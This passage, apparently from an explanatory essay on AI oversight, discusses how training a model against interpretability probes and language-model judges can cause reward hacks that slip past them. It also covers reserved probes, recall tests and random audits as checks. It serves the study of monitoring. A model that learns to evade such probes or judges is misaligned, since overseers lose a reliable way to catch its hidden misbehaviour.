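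The evidence on whether probes fail together is mixed. The monitoring probes that Prasad and colleagues kept out of the reward had nearly the same recall on the trained model as on the original. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, drift was concentrated at the penalized probe's layer and a nearby one, and an earlier layer showed none. A reserved probe at a distant layer might therefore still work after the drift, but it could miss the same hacks as the penalized probe if both were trained on the same examples.

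Training against one language-model judge did make other judges less accurate too. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A reserved probe is therefore a better check if it differs from the training probe in examples and method as well as layer.

Suppose a reserved probe passes 95% of sound training runs and 20% of bad ones. A run that passes has an 83% chance of being sound if half of all runs are sound, but a 35% chance if one in ten is. Discarding a failed run and starting again with a new seed doesn't change the probe's error rates. Training on the probe's score could increase the share of bad runs that pass, and repeatedly adjusting the training method until a run passes could do the same more slowly.

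Nanda questions how much would be lost if training made probes unreliable, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it for auditing. In the discussion below his post, he makes an exception for probes that detect misuse. Companies already use these probes as gates, so losing them would weaken a safeguard in current use.

After each training run, a reserved probe also needs the same recall test on labeled examples as after any other model update. Wong and colleagues used this test to find the hidden drop from 89% to 48%. Measuring drift doesn't require labels. Neither test covers kinds of misbehavior that first appear during the new run. To find those, people, hidden tests or some other check independent of the probe must examine a random sample of the new model's outputs, including those the probe scored low.
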